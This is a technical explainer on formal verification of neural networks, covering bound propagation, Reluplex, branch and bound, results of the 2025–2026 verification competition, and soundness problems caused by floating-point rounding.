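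*Keep It Real* (2025) examined defences that compress and reconstruct an image before classifying it. For one of them, replacing the attack's gradient with random noise made little difference to the results. The gradient evidently gave the attack no useful information, so the failure of gradient attacks was not evidence that the defence worked.

*Adversarial Robustness of Kernel Machines* (2026) compared PGD with a search that estimates gradients from the network's outputs alone. PGD was stronger on every type of model except one, and the paper concludes that only this type has hidden gradients. The conclusion about the exception is well supported, but the comparison is weaker evidence that the other types don't have hidden gradients. The alternative search estimated each gradient from only 16 or 32 samples, so it might have lost to PGD even if PGD was missing violations too. *Auto-ART* (2026),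 a literature review, still lists hidden gradients as a recurring problem. Its examples include a popular form of adversarial training, which makes models appear more robust than they are under some training settings, and defences that clean an image with a generative model, where testers had computed the gradients incorrectly.

### When a program reports a failed search as a proof

SobolBox, the program from the first section, reports UNSAT when its search finds nothing, and its results on verification problems show how often that answer is wrong. It chooses its samples with a Sobol sequence, which spreads them evenly over the region and leaves fewer large gaps than random points do.

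In the 2025 competition, Kaulen and colleagues credited SobolBox with 1,122 correct UNSAT verdicts in the main group of problems. Only two programs had more, and both compute actual bounds. But the competition counted an UNSAT verdict as correct whenever no other program refuted it with a valid counterexample.

Under a strict rule for accepting counterexamples, SobolBox also had 55 incorrect results or missing counterexamples, compared with five for the next-worst program. Under a second rule, which tolerates tiny numerical differences, it had 437, while no other program had more than 20. The increase of 382 equals the fall in SobolBox's credited UNSAT verdicts, from 1,122 to 740, so the additional counterexamples contradicted 382 of its claims of proof. Many of these may concern inputs with a margin extremely close to 0, so the number of serious errors may be lower than 437. Even 55 is far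 too many for a program whose UNSAT verdicts someone might rely on.

A wrong answer lost 150 points and a right one earned 10, so guessing UNSAT gains points on average if more than 15 out of 16 guesses are scored as correct. SobolBox could have reported "no violation found" instead, but that answer would have earned no points in the competition.

### Searching over prompts

Red-teaming a language model, which means trying to make it produce something it shouldn't, is the same kind of search over prompts. A prompt is a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words), which can't be changed by tiny amounts, so testers replace words or rephrase whole requests, keep the versions that come closer to a violation, and start again with a new idea when they get stuck. With 100,000 possible tokens, there are 10¹⁰⁰ prompts of 20 tokens, and testers try a negligible fraction of them. A harmful answer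 shows that the model can fail, but a long run of refusals shows only that these testers didn't find a failure with these methods. The 3/n bound applies if the prompts are a random sample from some source, such as ordinary users' requests, and even then it doesn't cover prompts that an attacker writes. Standard tests are also less settled than for image classifiers. *Auto-ART* finds that no single procedure yet covers fixed, randomised and multimodal systems together with agents, which act on a user's behalf.

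## Searches that end in a proof

A search can cover infinitely many inputs if it discards whole sets of them at a time. For each set, a verifier computes a number that the margin can't go below anywhere in the set. If this lower bound is positive, the set contains no counterexample and the verifier discards it. Otherwise it usually cuts the set into smaller ones and computes a bound for each. Once it has discarded every set, it has proven the property.

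Checking the linear regions one by one is a search of this kind, but an ACAS Xu network may have far too many to check. The verifiers in this section save work by discarding sets that each contain many linear regions.

### Interval bounds

The simplest lower bound comes from interval arithmetic. A verifier starts with the interval of each input and computes new intervals layer by layer. A weighted sum takes its lowest and highest values at the ends of the intervals. A ReLU turns an interval from l to u into one from max(0, l) to max(0, u).

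In the two-input network at ε = 0.7, both x1 + x2 and x1 − x2 lie between −1.4 and 1.4, so each ReLU outputs a value between 0 and 1.4. The margin is therefore at least 1.8 − 1.4 − 1.4 = −1.0. The earlier calculation showed that the lowest margin is 0.4, so this bound is correct but too low to prove that the margin is always positive.

The bound is too low because the first unit outputs 1.4 only at (0.7, 0.7) and the second only at (0.7, −0.7). No input makes both units output 1.4, but the intervals don't reflect that the units share their inputs. In a deep network, the bounds tend to get looser from layer to layer.

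Intervals become more accurate on smaller boxes. We can cut our box into four horizontal strips, each 0.35 high and as wide as the box. In the bottom strip, x2 runs from −0.7 to −0.35, so the units output at most 0.35 and 1.4 respectively, and the margin is at least 0.05. The other three strips give the same bound, so four short calculations prove the property. Like the grid in the earlier section, splitting the box works well only with few inputs. According to Kaulen and colleagues, PyRAT can split the inputs on smaller problems but splits the ReLUs of larger networks.

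Loose intervals still help find stable units. A unit is always active if its interval lies entirely above 0 and always inactive if its interval lies entirely below 0. In either case, the verifier can replace the ReLU with a linear function. Only the unstable units, whose intervals include both positive and negative numbers, make the problem hard.

### An exact encoding of a ReLU

Linear constraints can describe an unstable ReLU exactly with the help of one extra variable that must be 0 or 1. Let z be the unit's input, y its output, and l and u its lower and upper bounds, with l below 0 and u above 0. The constraints are:

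- y ≥ 0
- y ≥ z
- y ≤ u·a
- y ≤ z − l·(1 − a)
- a is 0 or 1

If a = 1, the fourth constraint becomes y ≤ z. Together with y ≥ z this gives y = z, and y ≥ 0 ensures that z isn't negative, so the unit is active. If a = 0, the third constraint becomes y ≤ 0, so y = 0, and y ≥ z ensures that z isn't positive. The unit is then inactive. No other combination of y and z satisfies the constraints.

Adding the weighted sums, the input box and the violation m ≤ 0 turns the verification query into a mixed-integer linear program, a type of problem that general-purpose solvers handle. Our network needs two binary variables, and an ACAS Xu network needs up to 300.

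### Reluplex

Katz and colleagues found that general-purpose solvers handled such encodings poorly because they tended to go through the combinations of active and inactive units. Their algorithm, Reluplex, delays deciding whether each unit is active or inactive for as long as possible. It extends the simplex method, a standard algorithm for linear constraints that gives every variable a provisional value and then repairs violated limits one at a time. Reluplex also allows a ReLU's input and output to be temporarily inconsistent, and repairs them in the same way.

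Here is one possible run on our network at ε = 1, where a violation exists. The units' inputs are z1 and z2 and their outputs are y1 and y2:

| Step | x1, x2 | z1, z2 | y1, y2 | Margin | What to repair next |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 1.8 | The margin must be 0 or less |
| Raise y1 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 1.8, 0 | 0 | y1 is 1.8 but z1 is 0 |
| Raise z1 through x1 | 1.8, 0 | 1.8, 1.8 | 1.8, 0 | 0 | x1 is outside the box |
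| Lower x1 and raise x2 | 1, 0.8 | 1.8, 0.2 | 1.8, 0 | 0 | y2 is 0 but z2 is 0.2 |
| Raise y2 | 1, 0.8 | 1.8, 0.2 | 1.8, 0.2 | −0.2 | Nothing |

The run ends at the counterexample (1, 0.8) without ever having to decide in advance which units are active.

Sometimes the repairs cycle, with each one breaking another constraint. When Reluplex has repaired the same ReLU five times, it splits the query into two cases. The unit's input is at least 0 in one case and at most 0 in the other, so the ReLU is linear in both. In the worst case, Reluplex splits on every ReLU and solves a linear problem for each combination of cases. The number of combinations is finite, so it is guaranteed to finish.

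Reluplex usually stops well before it has split on every ReLU, because each split also narrows the bounds of other variables. In the ACAS Xu experiments, splitting on about 10 percent of the ReLUs often fixed all the others. If some variable's lower bound rises above its upper bound, the case is impossible and Reluplex abandons it. Sometimes it can undo several splits at once. If a contradiction appears after eight nested splits but already follows from the first five, for example, Reluplex can undo the last three together.

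### Reluplex on the ACAS Xu networks

In 2017, Katz and colleagues ran Reluplex on their ten properties. Their results are now mainly of historical interest, but they show what a proof about a real network cost at the time:

| Property (paraphrased) | Result | Average time per solved network |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Score for "clear of conflict" is at most 1,500 when the intruder is distant and slow | 41 proved, 4 timed out | 2.7 hours |
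| 2. "Clear of conflict" is never the worst advisory in a similar situation | 1 proved, 35 violated | 8 minutes (proved), 39 minutes (violated) |
| 3. No "clear of conflict" when the intruder is straight ahead and approaching | 42 proved | 11 minutes |
| 4. No "clear of conflict" when the intruder is straight ahead and moving away more slowly | 42 proved | 5 minutes |
| 5. "Strong right" when the intruder is near and approaching from the left | 1 proved | 5.4 hours |
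| 6. "Clear of conflict" when the intruder is at least 12,000 feet away | 1 proved | 50 hours |
| 7. No strong turn when vertical separation is large | 1 timed out | – |
| 8. "Clear of conflict" or "weak left" when vertical separation is large | 1 violated | 11 hours |
| 9. "Strong left" for a nearby intruder, even after "weak right" | 1 proved | 28 hours |
| 10. "Clear of conflict" when the intruder is at least 36,000 feet away | 1 proved | 5.5 hours |

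Reluplex solved 166 of the 171 queries in a total of about 244 hours, proving the property in 130 and finding a counterexample in 36. For the tenth property it made 88,520 splits, nested at most 49 deep, which is a tiny fraction of the work of checking all 2³⁰⁰ patterns.

The counterexamples also needed interpretation. Katz and colleagues decided that the 35 violations of the second property were acceptable, because the networks are strongly biased towards repeating their previous advisory, even when the intruder is far away. The specification had included a requirement the designers didn't need. The violation of the eighth property was a real discrepancy from the original table. Simulations had already revealed it, and the plan was to retrain the network.

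The running time depended heavily on the size of the region. In a separate robustness test around five arbitrary inputs, Reluplex proved the property at one input in 6 seconds for a radius of 0.01 and in about four hours for a radius of 0.1.

Katz and colleagues also compared Reluplex with five general-purpose solvers on eight simple queries, with a limit of four hours each. Reluplex solved all eight, in 2 to 93 seconds. Gurobi, a commercial solver, solved three, two others solved two each, and the remaining two solved none. But all eight queries had counterexamples, so the comparison didn't test whether the solvers could prove a property.

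### The triangle relaxation

An exact query is hard because each a must be 0 or 1. If we let a be any number between 0 and 1, the query becomes an ordinary linear program, which solvers handle quickly. The constraints on each unstable unit then reduce to

y ≥ 0,  y ≥ z,  y ≤ u·(z − l)/(u − l).

With z on the horizontal axis and y on the vertical axis, these three inequalities enclose a triangle. The ReLU function follows the two lower sides, and the upper side runs from (l, 0) to (u, u). The triangle is a relaxation because it contains every pair (z, y) that the ReLU can produce and many that it can't. The lowest margin in the relaxation is therefore never above the network's lowest margin.

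In our network at ε = 0.7, l is −1.4 and u is 1.4 for both units, so the upper side is y ≤ 0.5·z + 0.7. The lowest margin in the relaxation is −0.3, which is much better than the −1.0 from intervals but still negative.

The relaxed linear program also returns a point where the margin is −0.3, such as (0.7, 0). Both units receive 0.7 there, and the triangles allow each to output 1.05, so the relaxed margin is 1.8 − 1.05 − 1.05 = −0.3. This corresponds to setting a to 0.75 for both units in the exact encoding, as if each were three-quarters active. The real units output 0.7 each, so the network's margin there is 0.4. The point is a spurious counterexample because the violation exists only in the relaxation.

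How tight a relaxation is depends on l and u. When Katz and colleagues encoded their queries for Gurobi, they used a single very large constant M instead of each unit's own bounds. This encoding is also exact, but its relaxation can be extremely loose. With M = 1,000, it would give our network a lower bound of about −999. Gurobi solved queries quickly when it didn't have to split cases, and timed out whenever it did. The large constant may have contributed to the timeouts, although such solvers can sometimes tighten constants themselves.

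### Linear bound propagation

Solving a linear program is fast for a small network but slow for one with a hundred thousand units, especially if the verifier has to do it for thousands of cases. CROWN is a faster method that replaces each ReLU with straight lines and then combines the lines by substitution. For an unstable unit it uses two lines:

α·z ≤ y ≤ u·(z − l)/(u − l),

where α can be any number from 0 to 1. The upper line is the same as in the triangle.

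CROWN starts with the formula for the margin and works backwards through the layers. It replaces each ReLU output that lowers the margin with the upper line, and each one that raises the margin with the lower line. It then writes each z as a weighted sum of the previous layer's outputs and repeats the process until only the network's inputs remain.

Both units in our network lower the margin, so the upper line applies to both:

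m ≥ 1.8 − (0.5·(x1 + x2) + 0.7) − (0.5·(x1 − x2) + 0.7) = 0.4 − x1.

The margin is at least 0.4 − x1 everywhere in the box. That expression is lowest at x1 = 0.7, where it equals −0.3, so CROWN gives the same bound as the triangle relaxation without solving a linear program. In deeper networks its bound is often worse, because CROWN uses only one lower line for each unit, while the linear program can use both lower sides of the triangle.

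The original method picks α = 1 for a unit if u is larger than the distance from l to 0, and otherwise α = 0. A later version, α-CROWN, adjusts the slopes by gradient ascent to raise the bound. This is much safer than using gradients to look for violations, because every α between 0 and 1 gives a valid bound. A bad choice can only make the bound too weak. CROWN mostly multiplies large tables of numbers, which graphics processors (GPUs) do very fast.

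### Splitting the undecided cases

None of these methods has proven our property yet, except by cutting up the box. In a network with many inputs, it is usually better to split on a ReLU. The triangle relaxation at ε = 0.7 gives the following bounds:

| Case | Lower bound | Next step |
|---|---|---|
| Whole box | −0.3 | Split on the first ReLU |
| First ReLU inactive | 0.4 | Discard |
| First ReLU active | −0.3 | Split on the second ReLU |
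| First active, second inactive | 0.4 | Discard |
| Both active | 0.4 | Discard |

If the first ReLU is inactive, it outputs 0 and the second outputs at most 1.4, so the margin is at least 0.4.

If the first ReLU is active, it outputs exactly x1 + x2, but the second is still relaxed to a triangle. The relaxation's lowest point is now the corner (0.7, 0.7), where the second unit receives 0 and the triangle allows it to output 0.7. The network's actual margin there is 0.4, so this counterexample is spurious too. Splitting on the second ReLU removes the last triangle. The margin is then either 1.8 − x1 − x2 or 1.8 − 2·x1, and both are at least 0.4 in the box. The verifier has discarded every case, so the property holds.

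The proof took five bounds, one more than the number of linear regions, so it saved no work here. But one bound covered both linear regions where the first ReLU is inactive, and such savings grow with the size of the network. If a verifier discards a case after 20 splits in a network with 300 ReLUs, the bound for that case covers up to 2²⁸⁰ activation patterns.

### Branch and bound

The same procedure works for any ReLU network and is called branch and bound. Bunel and colleagues showed that several verifiers that looked quite different, including Reluplex, fit this description. A typical modern version works like this:

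1. Search for a counterexample with PGD or another attack. If one turns up, answer SAT.
2. Put the whole query on a list of undecided cases.
3. Take a case from the list and compute a lower bound on its margin. If the bound is positive, discard the case.
4. Otherwise, run the network on the point where the relaxation's margin is lowest. If the real margin there is 0 or less, answer SAT.
5. If the counterexample is spurious, choose an unstable ReLU, split the case in two, and put both halves on the list.
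6. Repeat from step 3. If the list is empty, answer UNSAT.

The attack makes the search faster when the property is false. At ε = 1, PGD can find a violation in our network before the verifier has computed any bounds. The relaxation could also have led to a violation without an attack, because its lowest margin, −1.2, is at (1, 0), where the network's actual margin is also negative.

Branch and bound always finishes in principle, because a network has finitely many ReLUs and each split fixes one of them. Once a case has no unstable ReLUs left, the network is linear there, so a linear program finds the exact minimum and any counterexample it returns is real. This argument fails for a verifier that splits on ReLUs but computes bounds only with intervals. With both of our units active, the interval bound is still −1.0, although no ReLUs are left to split.

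A verifier based on CROWN also has to take the splits into account. Suppose that in the case x1 + x2 ≤ 0 we want a lower bound for 1 − x1 − x2. The minimum is −0.4 over the whole box at ε = 0.7, but 1 within this case. We can use the condition by adding β·(x1 + x2) to the function for some β ≥ 0. The added term is never positive in this case, so a lower bound for the new function also holds for the old one. With β = 1 the new function equals 1 everywhere, which gives a lower bound of 1. β-CROWN searches for good values of β the way α-CROWN searches for slopes.

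Some verifiers also look for extra inequalities, called cutting planes, that hold for the network but exclude spurious counterexamples. For our network, y1 + y2 ≤ 1.4 holds at every point in the box. Adding it to the triangle relaxation would raise the bound from −0.3 to 0.4 without a split. Such an inequality is hard to find without already knowing the answer. Kaulen and colleagues list two cutting-plane methods in α,β-CROWN.

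### Refining a simplified network

Counterexample-guided abstraction refinement also relies on spurious counterexamples, but it refines the network instead of splitting the input region. The verifier first builds a simpler network whose margin is never above the original's, so if the property holds for the simpler network, it also holds for the original. If the simpler network has a counterexample, the verifier runs the original on it. If the original satisfies the property on that input, the counterexample is spurious, and the verifier restores some of the missing detail and tries again. Elboher and colleagues built a framework of this kind that simplifies networks by merging units.

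We can merge the two units of our network because neither x1 + x2 nor x1 − x2 is ever greater than x1 + ε in the box. This gives a network with a single unit:

m′(x) = 1.8 − 2·ReLU(x1 + ε).

At ε = 0.4, the merged network's lowest margin is 1.8 − 1.6 = 0.2, so one unit is enough to prove the property. At ε = 0.7, its lowest margin is −1.0, which it reaches at (0.7, 0) among other points. The original network's margin there is 0.4, so the point is not a real counterexample and the verifier has to refine. Separating the merged unit restores the original network, so the simplification doesn't help at this ε.

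In a large network, many units might stay merged. But each round requires a complete search of the current network, and if refinement goes too far, the early rounds are wasted. Katz and colleagues describe an early version from 2010, which replaced smooth activation functions with piecewise linear ones and made the approximation more accurate after each spurious counterexample. It could handle networks with at most 20 hidden units.

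### Which case to examine first

Ordinary branch and bound often takes the undecided cases in the order in which it created them. If the property is false, one real counterexample is enough, so a better order could finish the search much sooner. Zhang, Bandara and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Neural Network Verification via Order Leading Exploration of Branch-and-Bound Trees*, rank each undecided case by how likely it is to contain a violation:

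λ·(number of splits / number of ReLUs) + (1 − λ)·(bound / lowest bound).

Cases with a very negative bound get a high score. Cases with many splits do too, because a relaxation with fewer triangles is less likely to give a negative bound by mistake. In the experiments, λ was 0.5 and the networks had between 512 and 6,756 ReLUs, so even 50 splits would add at most 0.05 to the score. The order therefore depended almost entirely on the bounds.

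The program Oliva has two versions. The greedy version always follows the branch with the highest score. The other also picks branches at random, often at first and less often later, in case the scores are misleading.

Zhang and colleagues tested the greedy and partly random versions on 690 robustness problems with five image classifiers and a limit of 1,000 seconds per problem. The greedy version solved 539, the partly random version solved 510, and a baseline without the new order solved 276. The baseline used the same relaxation and the same rule for choosing ReLUs, so this is good evidence that the order matters on these problems.

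The comparison with other verifiers is harder to interpret. NeuralSAT solved 343 problems and α,β-CROWN solved 307, but Zhang and colleagues ran the tests on an eight-core server and list no GPU, which α,β-CROWN is designed to use. They also chose the radius around each image so that the baseline had to split at least once, which excluded the problems that a single bound can settle.

If the property is true, the verifier has to discard every case, so checking them in a better order should make little difference. Consistent with this, Zhang and colleagues found Oliva most efficient on false properties and expected little slowdown on the others. Oliva's greedy version had a median speed 2.2 times that of the baseline and a best speed 81 times that of the baseline, but on one problem it took roughly 50 times as long.

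### Which ReLU to split

The choice of which ReLU to split also affects how many cases a proof needs when the property is true. A good split leaves two cases that are both much easier than the original. *Lookahead Branching for Neural Network Verification* (Davis, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that tries several splits before choosing one. For each candidate ReLU, the program splits the case provisionally, computes new bounds, splits again, and scores the progress. Then it returns to the original case and makes the split with the best score.

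Marabou scores a split by how many other ReLUs it stabilises. If a split stabilises p ReLUs in one case and q in the other, its score is p·q/(p + q + 1). Stabilising nine in one case and one in the other scores 0.8, while stabilising five in each scores 2.3. The formula gives balanced splits higher scores because a case with few stabilised ReLUs can be almost as hard to solve as the original problem.

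Looking ahead takes a lot of computation, so Davis and colleagues look two splits ahead only near the start of the search, where a bad choice affects everything after it. In the Marabou experiments, they considered ten candidates at a time. FSB, a widely used earlier method, looks one split ahead at every stage.

The trial splits can also reveal facts that hold in every case. Suppose a unit's input is between −1 and 3 before a trial split, then between 0.2 and 3 in one case and between 0.5 and 2 in the other. The two cases cover every possibility, so the input is always at least 0.2 and the unit is always active. The verifier can record this and never split on that unit. Davis and colleagues used such facts in Marabou but not in α,β-CROWN. CROWN chooses the slope of each lower line from the unit's bounds, and narrower bounds can change the slope and make the final result worse.

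Lookahead solved up to 57 percent more problems. In *Learning Lookahead Lemmas for Neural Network Verification*, Davis and Wu (2026) then developed the idea of recording such facts for both verifiers and proved up to 34 percent more properties. Both figures are best cases, so the typical improvement was smaller.

### Results of the 2025 competition

The yearly competition gives a broader view of what these programs can do. In 2025, the regular track had 16 sets of problems. Kaulen and colleagues report the following numbers of solved problems for the six entrants that compute actual bounds:

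| Verifier | Properties proved | Violations found | Total | Problem sets entered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 1,493 | 1,082 | 2,575 | 16 |
| NeuralSAT | 1,382 | 1,055 | 2,437 | 16 |
| PyRAT | 1,074 | 1,018 | 2,092 | 15 |
| CORA | 926 | 946 | 1,872 | 14 |
| nnenum | 810 | 786 | 1,596 | 11 |
| NNV | 747 | 354 | 1,101 | 15 |

The totals depend partly on how many sets each team entered. nnenum solved more problems than NNV although it entered four fewer sets. Kaulen and colleagues observe that the best programs are now similar because they combine linear bound propagation on GPUs with branch and bound. α,β-CROWN won again in July 2026.

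The problems varied a lot in size:

| Problem set | Parameters | Inputs that can change | Time limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence classifiers (safeNLP) | 4,000 | 30 | 20 seconds |
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 5 | 116 seconds |
| Small vision transformers (extended track) | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 | 100 seconds |
| CIFAR-100 image classifiers | 2.5–3.8 million | 3,072 | 100 seconds |
| Tiny ImageNet image classifier | 3.6 million | 9,408 | 100 seconds |

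A few networks were larger, but their size is misleading. The two-level lattice networks have only two inputs, and most of their weights are 0. Some image generators have up to 68 million parameters but only five inputs, each restricted to a small range. The largest network, with 138 million parameters, was in the extended track, and its queries include the single-pixel changes mentioned earlier.

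### Comparison with language models

Large language models are far bigger than any of these networks. Kimi K2, which Moonshot AI released in 2025, has about a trillion parameters, roughly 7,000 times as many as the largest network in the competition and 280,000 times as many as the Tiny ImageNet classifier.

The vision transformers are closer to language models in design because they use the same attention mechanism, which computes how much each part of the input should influence the others. But they are about 13 million times smaller than Kimi K2. Their developers had to limit them to two or three layers and replace a standard operation with a simpler one to make verification feasible. The two models classify only about 60 percent of their test images correctly. So a proof about one of these networks is no evidence that current verifiers could handle a language model.

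### Why the solve rates don't generalise

The share of problems solved isn't a reliable success rate, because the problems aren't a random sample. Some of the ways people chose them raise the share, and others lower it.

Some choices make the problems easier. A set of problems enters the regular track only if at least half of the teams vote for it, and teams have little reason to vote for problems that their programs can't read. Each set has a total time limit of six hours, which favours problems that a verifier can finish in a minute or two. Developers also trained some of the networks to make proofs easier, and teams can tune their programs to each set in advance.

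Other choices make the problems harder. The developers of the CIFAR-100 set removed every image that the basic version of CROWN could already verify. For the vision transformers, the filter described earlier also removed most images with known violations. Suppose a simple method proves the property for 700 of 1,000 images, and an attack finds counterexamples for another 200. If the competition uses only the remaining 100 and a verifier solves 40 of them, its success rate is 40 percent. On all 1,000 images, the success rate for the same verifier and network would be 94 percent.

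The official scores are even less suitable as success rates, because they are relative. The best program on each set receives 100 points, however many problems it left unsolved. Under the more tolerant rule for counterexamples, α,β-CROWN received 1,600 points, the maximum in the regular track. No other program did better on any of the 16 sets, but the score doesn't show how many problems α,β-CROWN solved.

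## When the verdict itself can be wrong

Like any program, a verifier can have bugs. Anyone can check a counterexample by running it, but an UNSAT answer, which means that no counterexample exists, usually comes with nothing to check. A wrong UNSAT answer can therefore go unnoticed until someone finds a counterexample by other means.

Rounding can make a verdict wrong even when the verifier has no bugs. Most verifiers analyse the network as a function on real numbers, but the program that people run rounds its results and so computes a slightly different function. Proving that the real-number function has no counterexample therefore doesn't prove that the property always holds for the program.

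### How rounding changes the margin

Computers store most numbers in floating point, which keeps about seven significant decimal digits in a 32-bit number and about sixteen in a 64-bit number. Tsao and Talbot (2026) point out in *Towards Continuous Constraint Programming for Sound Neural Network Verification* that even 0.1 cannot be stored exactly, and that (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 differs from 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3). Different processors may add the same long sum in different orders, so the same network can give slightly different outputs on two machines.

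Suppose two computers keep only three significant digits. In the two-input network with ε = 0.898, the lowest margin is 1.8 − 2ε = 0.004, so the property holds. At the point (0.898, 0.351), the units receive 1.249 and 0.547. Both computers round 1.249 to 1.25, but they subtract in different orders:

- The first computes 1.80 − 1.25 = 0.55 and then 0.55 − 0.547 = 0.003.
- The second computes 1.80 − 0.547 = 1.253, rounds it to 1.25, and then gets 1.25 − 1.25 = 0.

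The same input is a violation on the second computer but not on the first, so UNSAT is correct for the real-number network but wrong for the second computer's program. The opposite error can also occur. At (0.9, 0.353) the exact margin is 0, which is a violation, but the first computer gets 0.003, so there is no violation in its program.

In this network, rounding matters only when the margin is close to 0. At ε = 0.7 the lowest margin is 0.4, and the four rounding steps can change it by at most 0.02 in total. Real computers round far more finely, but a large network takes millions of steps, and large weights can magnify the errors.

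### Two scorings in 2025

In the 2025 competition, Kaulen and colleagues found counterexamples that violated the property on one machine but not on another, a problem they had not noticed in earlier years. They therefore scored the results twice, first under a strict rule that a counterexample had to violate the property when the organisers ran it, and then under a rule that allowed it to fall short of a violation by up to 10⁻⁶.

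| Verifier | Score, strict | Score, with tolerance | Errors, strict | Errors, with tolerance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 1,566.9 | 1,600.0 | 0 | 0 |
| NeuralSAT | 1,430.2 | 1,360.1 | 5 | 17 |
| PyRAT | 1,228.4 | 1,218.5 | 0 | 2 |
| CORA | 987.2 | 954.6 | 2 | 20 |
| NNV | 796.4 | 697.3 | 0 | 19 |
| nnenum | 740.3 | 740.8 | 0 | 0 |

The errors include claimed violations without a valid counterexample. Excluding SobolBox, their number rose from 7 to 58, and NNV and nnenum swapped fifth and sixth place.

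All 51 additional errors came from three sets of problems. The CIFAR-100 image classifiers accounted for 19 of them. NNV reported proofs for 190 of the 200 properties in this set, and under the strict rule it came first with 1,900 points. But α,β-CROWN received credit for 29 violations in the same set. Since 190 and 29 add up to 219, at least 19 properties counted as both proved and violated. With the tolerance, 19 of NNV's proofs became errors. Each error scored −150 points, so NNV's total fell to −1,140 and it came last.

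The larger count isn't necessarily the more accurate one. If the lowest margin is 0.0000005, the property holds, but a "counterexample" can still fall within the tolerance. PyRAT's two additional errors may be correct verdicts that were counted as wrong for this reason. It ran without a GPU that year, and its developers say it accounts for rounding.

The other 30 errors were certainly wrong answers, because they came from a set in which every property was false by design. These false proofs had received 300 points under the strict rule.

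### The rule in 2026

Ladner and colleagues object that a tolerance can turn an UNSAT problem into a SAT one. In 2026 a counterexample's input had to be exactly within the region, and the organisers ran it with a fixed version of the software. If the output violated the property exactly, the counterexample refuted any claim that the property had been proved. If the output fell short of a violation by at most 10⁻⁴, the counterexample still earned full points but didn't refute such a claim.

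Two contradictory answers can therefore both earn points. Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that their reference run also involves rounding, so whether a borderline counterexample counts depends on the software and hardware they chose.

The competition still accepts any proof that nobody refutes. In 2026 it credited ACT, a program from the University of New South Wales, with proving all 200 properties of the small vision transformers. The next-best program, the overall winner α,β-CROWN, proved 123. No program found a violation, but the developers of this benchmark had removed most images with known violations, and they warned that it might not reveal unsound verifiers. The results don't show whether ACT solved 77 problems that α,β-CROWN could not or whether some of its proofs are false.

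Agreement between verifiers is better evidence, but it is weaker if they share code. SuperSimple, a deliberately basic entrant, computes its bounds with the same library as α,β-CROWN, so a bug in that library could cause both to return wrong verdicts.

### Planted counterexamples

A more direct test is to give a verifier a property that is known to be false. The SAT ReLU problems do this with logic formulas, and *SoundnessBench* (2024) does it with networks trained to be wrong on some inputs chosen in advance, but correct and robust on most others. The result is much like the narrow dip in the first section. If a verifier answers UNSAT for a region that contains one of these planted counterexamples, the verifier has an error.

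The counterexamples have to be hard to find because most verifiers begin with an attack. If PGD finds a violation in the first second, the code that computes bounds never runs, and any bug in it stays hidden. The training therefore aims to remove violations that ordinary attacks would find.

*SoundnessBench* contains 26 networks with 206 planted counterexamples. The networks include convolutional networks and vision transformers, and some use smooth activation functions instead of ReLU. The tests revealed bugs in the well-known verifiers α,β-CROWN, Marabou and NeuralSAT.

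The 30 false proofs in the 2025 competition came from a version of this benchmark, which the α,β-CROWN team had submitted. CORA reported 18 of them and NeuralSAT 12, while α,β-CROWN found a violation in all 50 problems. In the 2026 version, the competition penalised NeuralSAT for eight answers and α,β-CROWN for one.

Passing such a test is weaker evidence than failing it, because a verifier may be correct on every planted case but wrong elsewhere. Vibecheck came second in 2026 and had no incorrect results in the regular track, although its developers built it in two months with an AI coding tool. This good record doesn't prove that the code is sound.

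### Networks designed to mislead a verifier

Rounding errors are more dangerous when someone causes them on purpose. *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* (2020) presents adversarial images that exploit the difference between the real-number arithmetic assumed in proofs and the floating-point arithmetic computers use. It also shows that someone who can change a network's weights or architecture can make the verifier CROWN return wrong results. Zombori and colleagues published a similar demonstration in 2021.

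An attacker could build such a network around the sum 1,000 + 1 − 1,000, which is 1 in exact arithmetic. A computer that keeps three significant digits gets 0 if it adds first, because it rounds 1,001 to 1,000, but gets 1 if it first subtracts 1,000 from 1,000. The attacker would make the network's margin positive if the result is 1 and negative if it is 0. The network would then have the property in exact arithmetic but violate it for every input on the computer that adds first. The same would happen in 32-bit floating-point arithmetic with 16,777,216 in place of 1,000.

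*No Soundness in the Real World* presents networks that detect the order and precision of a machine's operations and behave differently on different machines. These networks misled every verifier tested. The paper calls a verifier theoretically sound if it correctly bounds the network's real-number output, and practically sound if it bounds what the deployed program computes. It proves that interval analysis and its variants can be theoretically sound without being practically sound, and argues that practical soundness takes much more computation.

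So the problem was still unsolved in 2025, although competitions now test for wrong proofs and some tools account for their own rounding. It matters most to someone who receives a network from an untrusted supplier, because ordinary training is unlikely to produce a switch like the one above.

The 2020 paper suggests either modeling floating-point arithmetic correctly in both the verifier and the deployed program or using quantized networks, which can compute with integers. Integer addition gives the same result in any order as long as the numbers fit in memory.

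### Rounding outwards

A verifier can protect its calculations from rounding error by rounding every lower bound down and every upper bound up, so that the exact value always stays between them. In the three-digit example, the first unit's 1.249 becomes the interval from 1.24 to 1.25. Subtracting this interval from 1.80 gives 0.55 to 0.56, and then subtracting 0.547 gives 0.003 to 0.013, which contains the exact margin of 0.004.

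But the second computer's result of 0 is outside it. Outward rounding gives a correct bound for the real-number network and for a program that performs the same operations in the same order, but not for every program that runs the network.

Sound rounding is also slow on an ordinary processor, because the program has to keep switching the rounding direction. PyTorch, the library that PyRAT uses on GPUs, doesn't let programs control that direction, so PyRAT guarantees sound rounding only without a GPU.

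Tsao and Talbot wrote a solver called JET that rounds outwards on GPUs as well. It cuts the input box into smaller boxes, propagates intervals forwards and backwards through the network, and discards a box if the intervals rule out a violation. It also tests the midpoint of each remaining box. If it reaches boxes 10⁻⁶ wide without deciding them, it returns "unknown".

They compared it with four other verifiers on nine SAT ReLU problems, with a limit of five minutes each and all initial attacks switched off:

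| Verifier | Correct | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| NeuralSAT, with or without GPU | 8 | 0 | 1 |
| Marabou, without GPU | 6 | 0 | 3 |
| JET, with or without GPU | 2 | 0 | 7 |
| PyRAT, without GPU (sound rounding) | 1 | 0 | 8 |
| PyRAT, with GPU | 1 | 2 | 6 |
| α,β-CROWN, without GPU | 0 | 2 | 7 |
| α,β-CROWN, with GPU | 0 | 1 | 8 |

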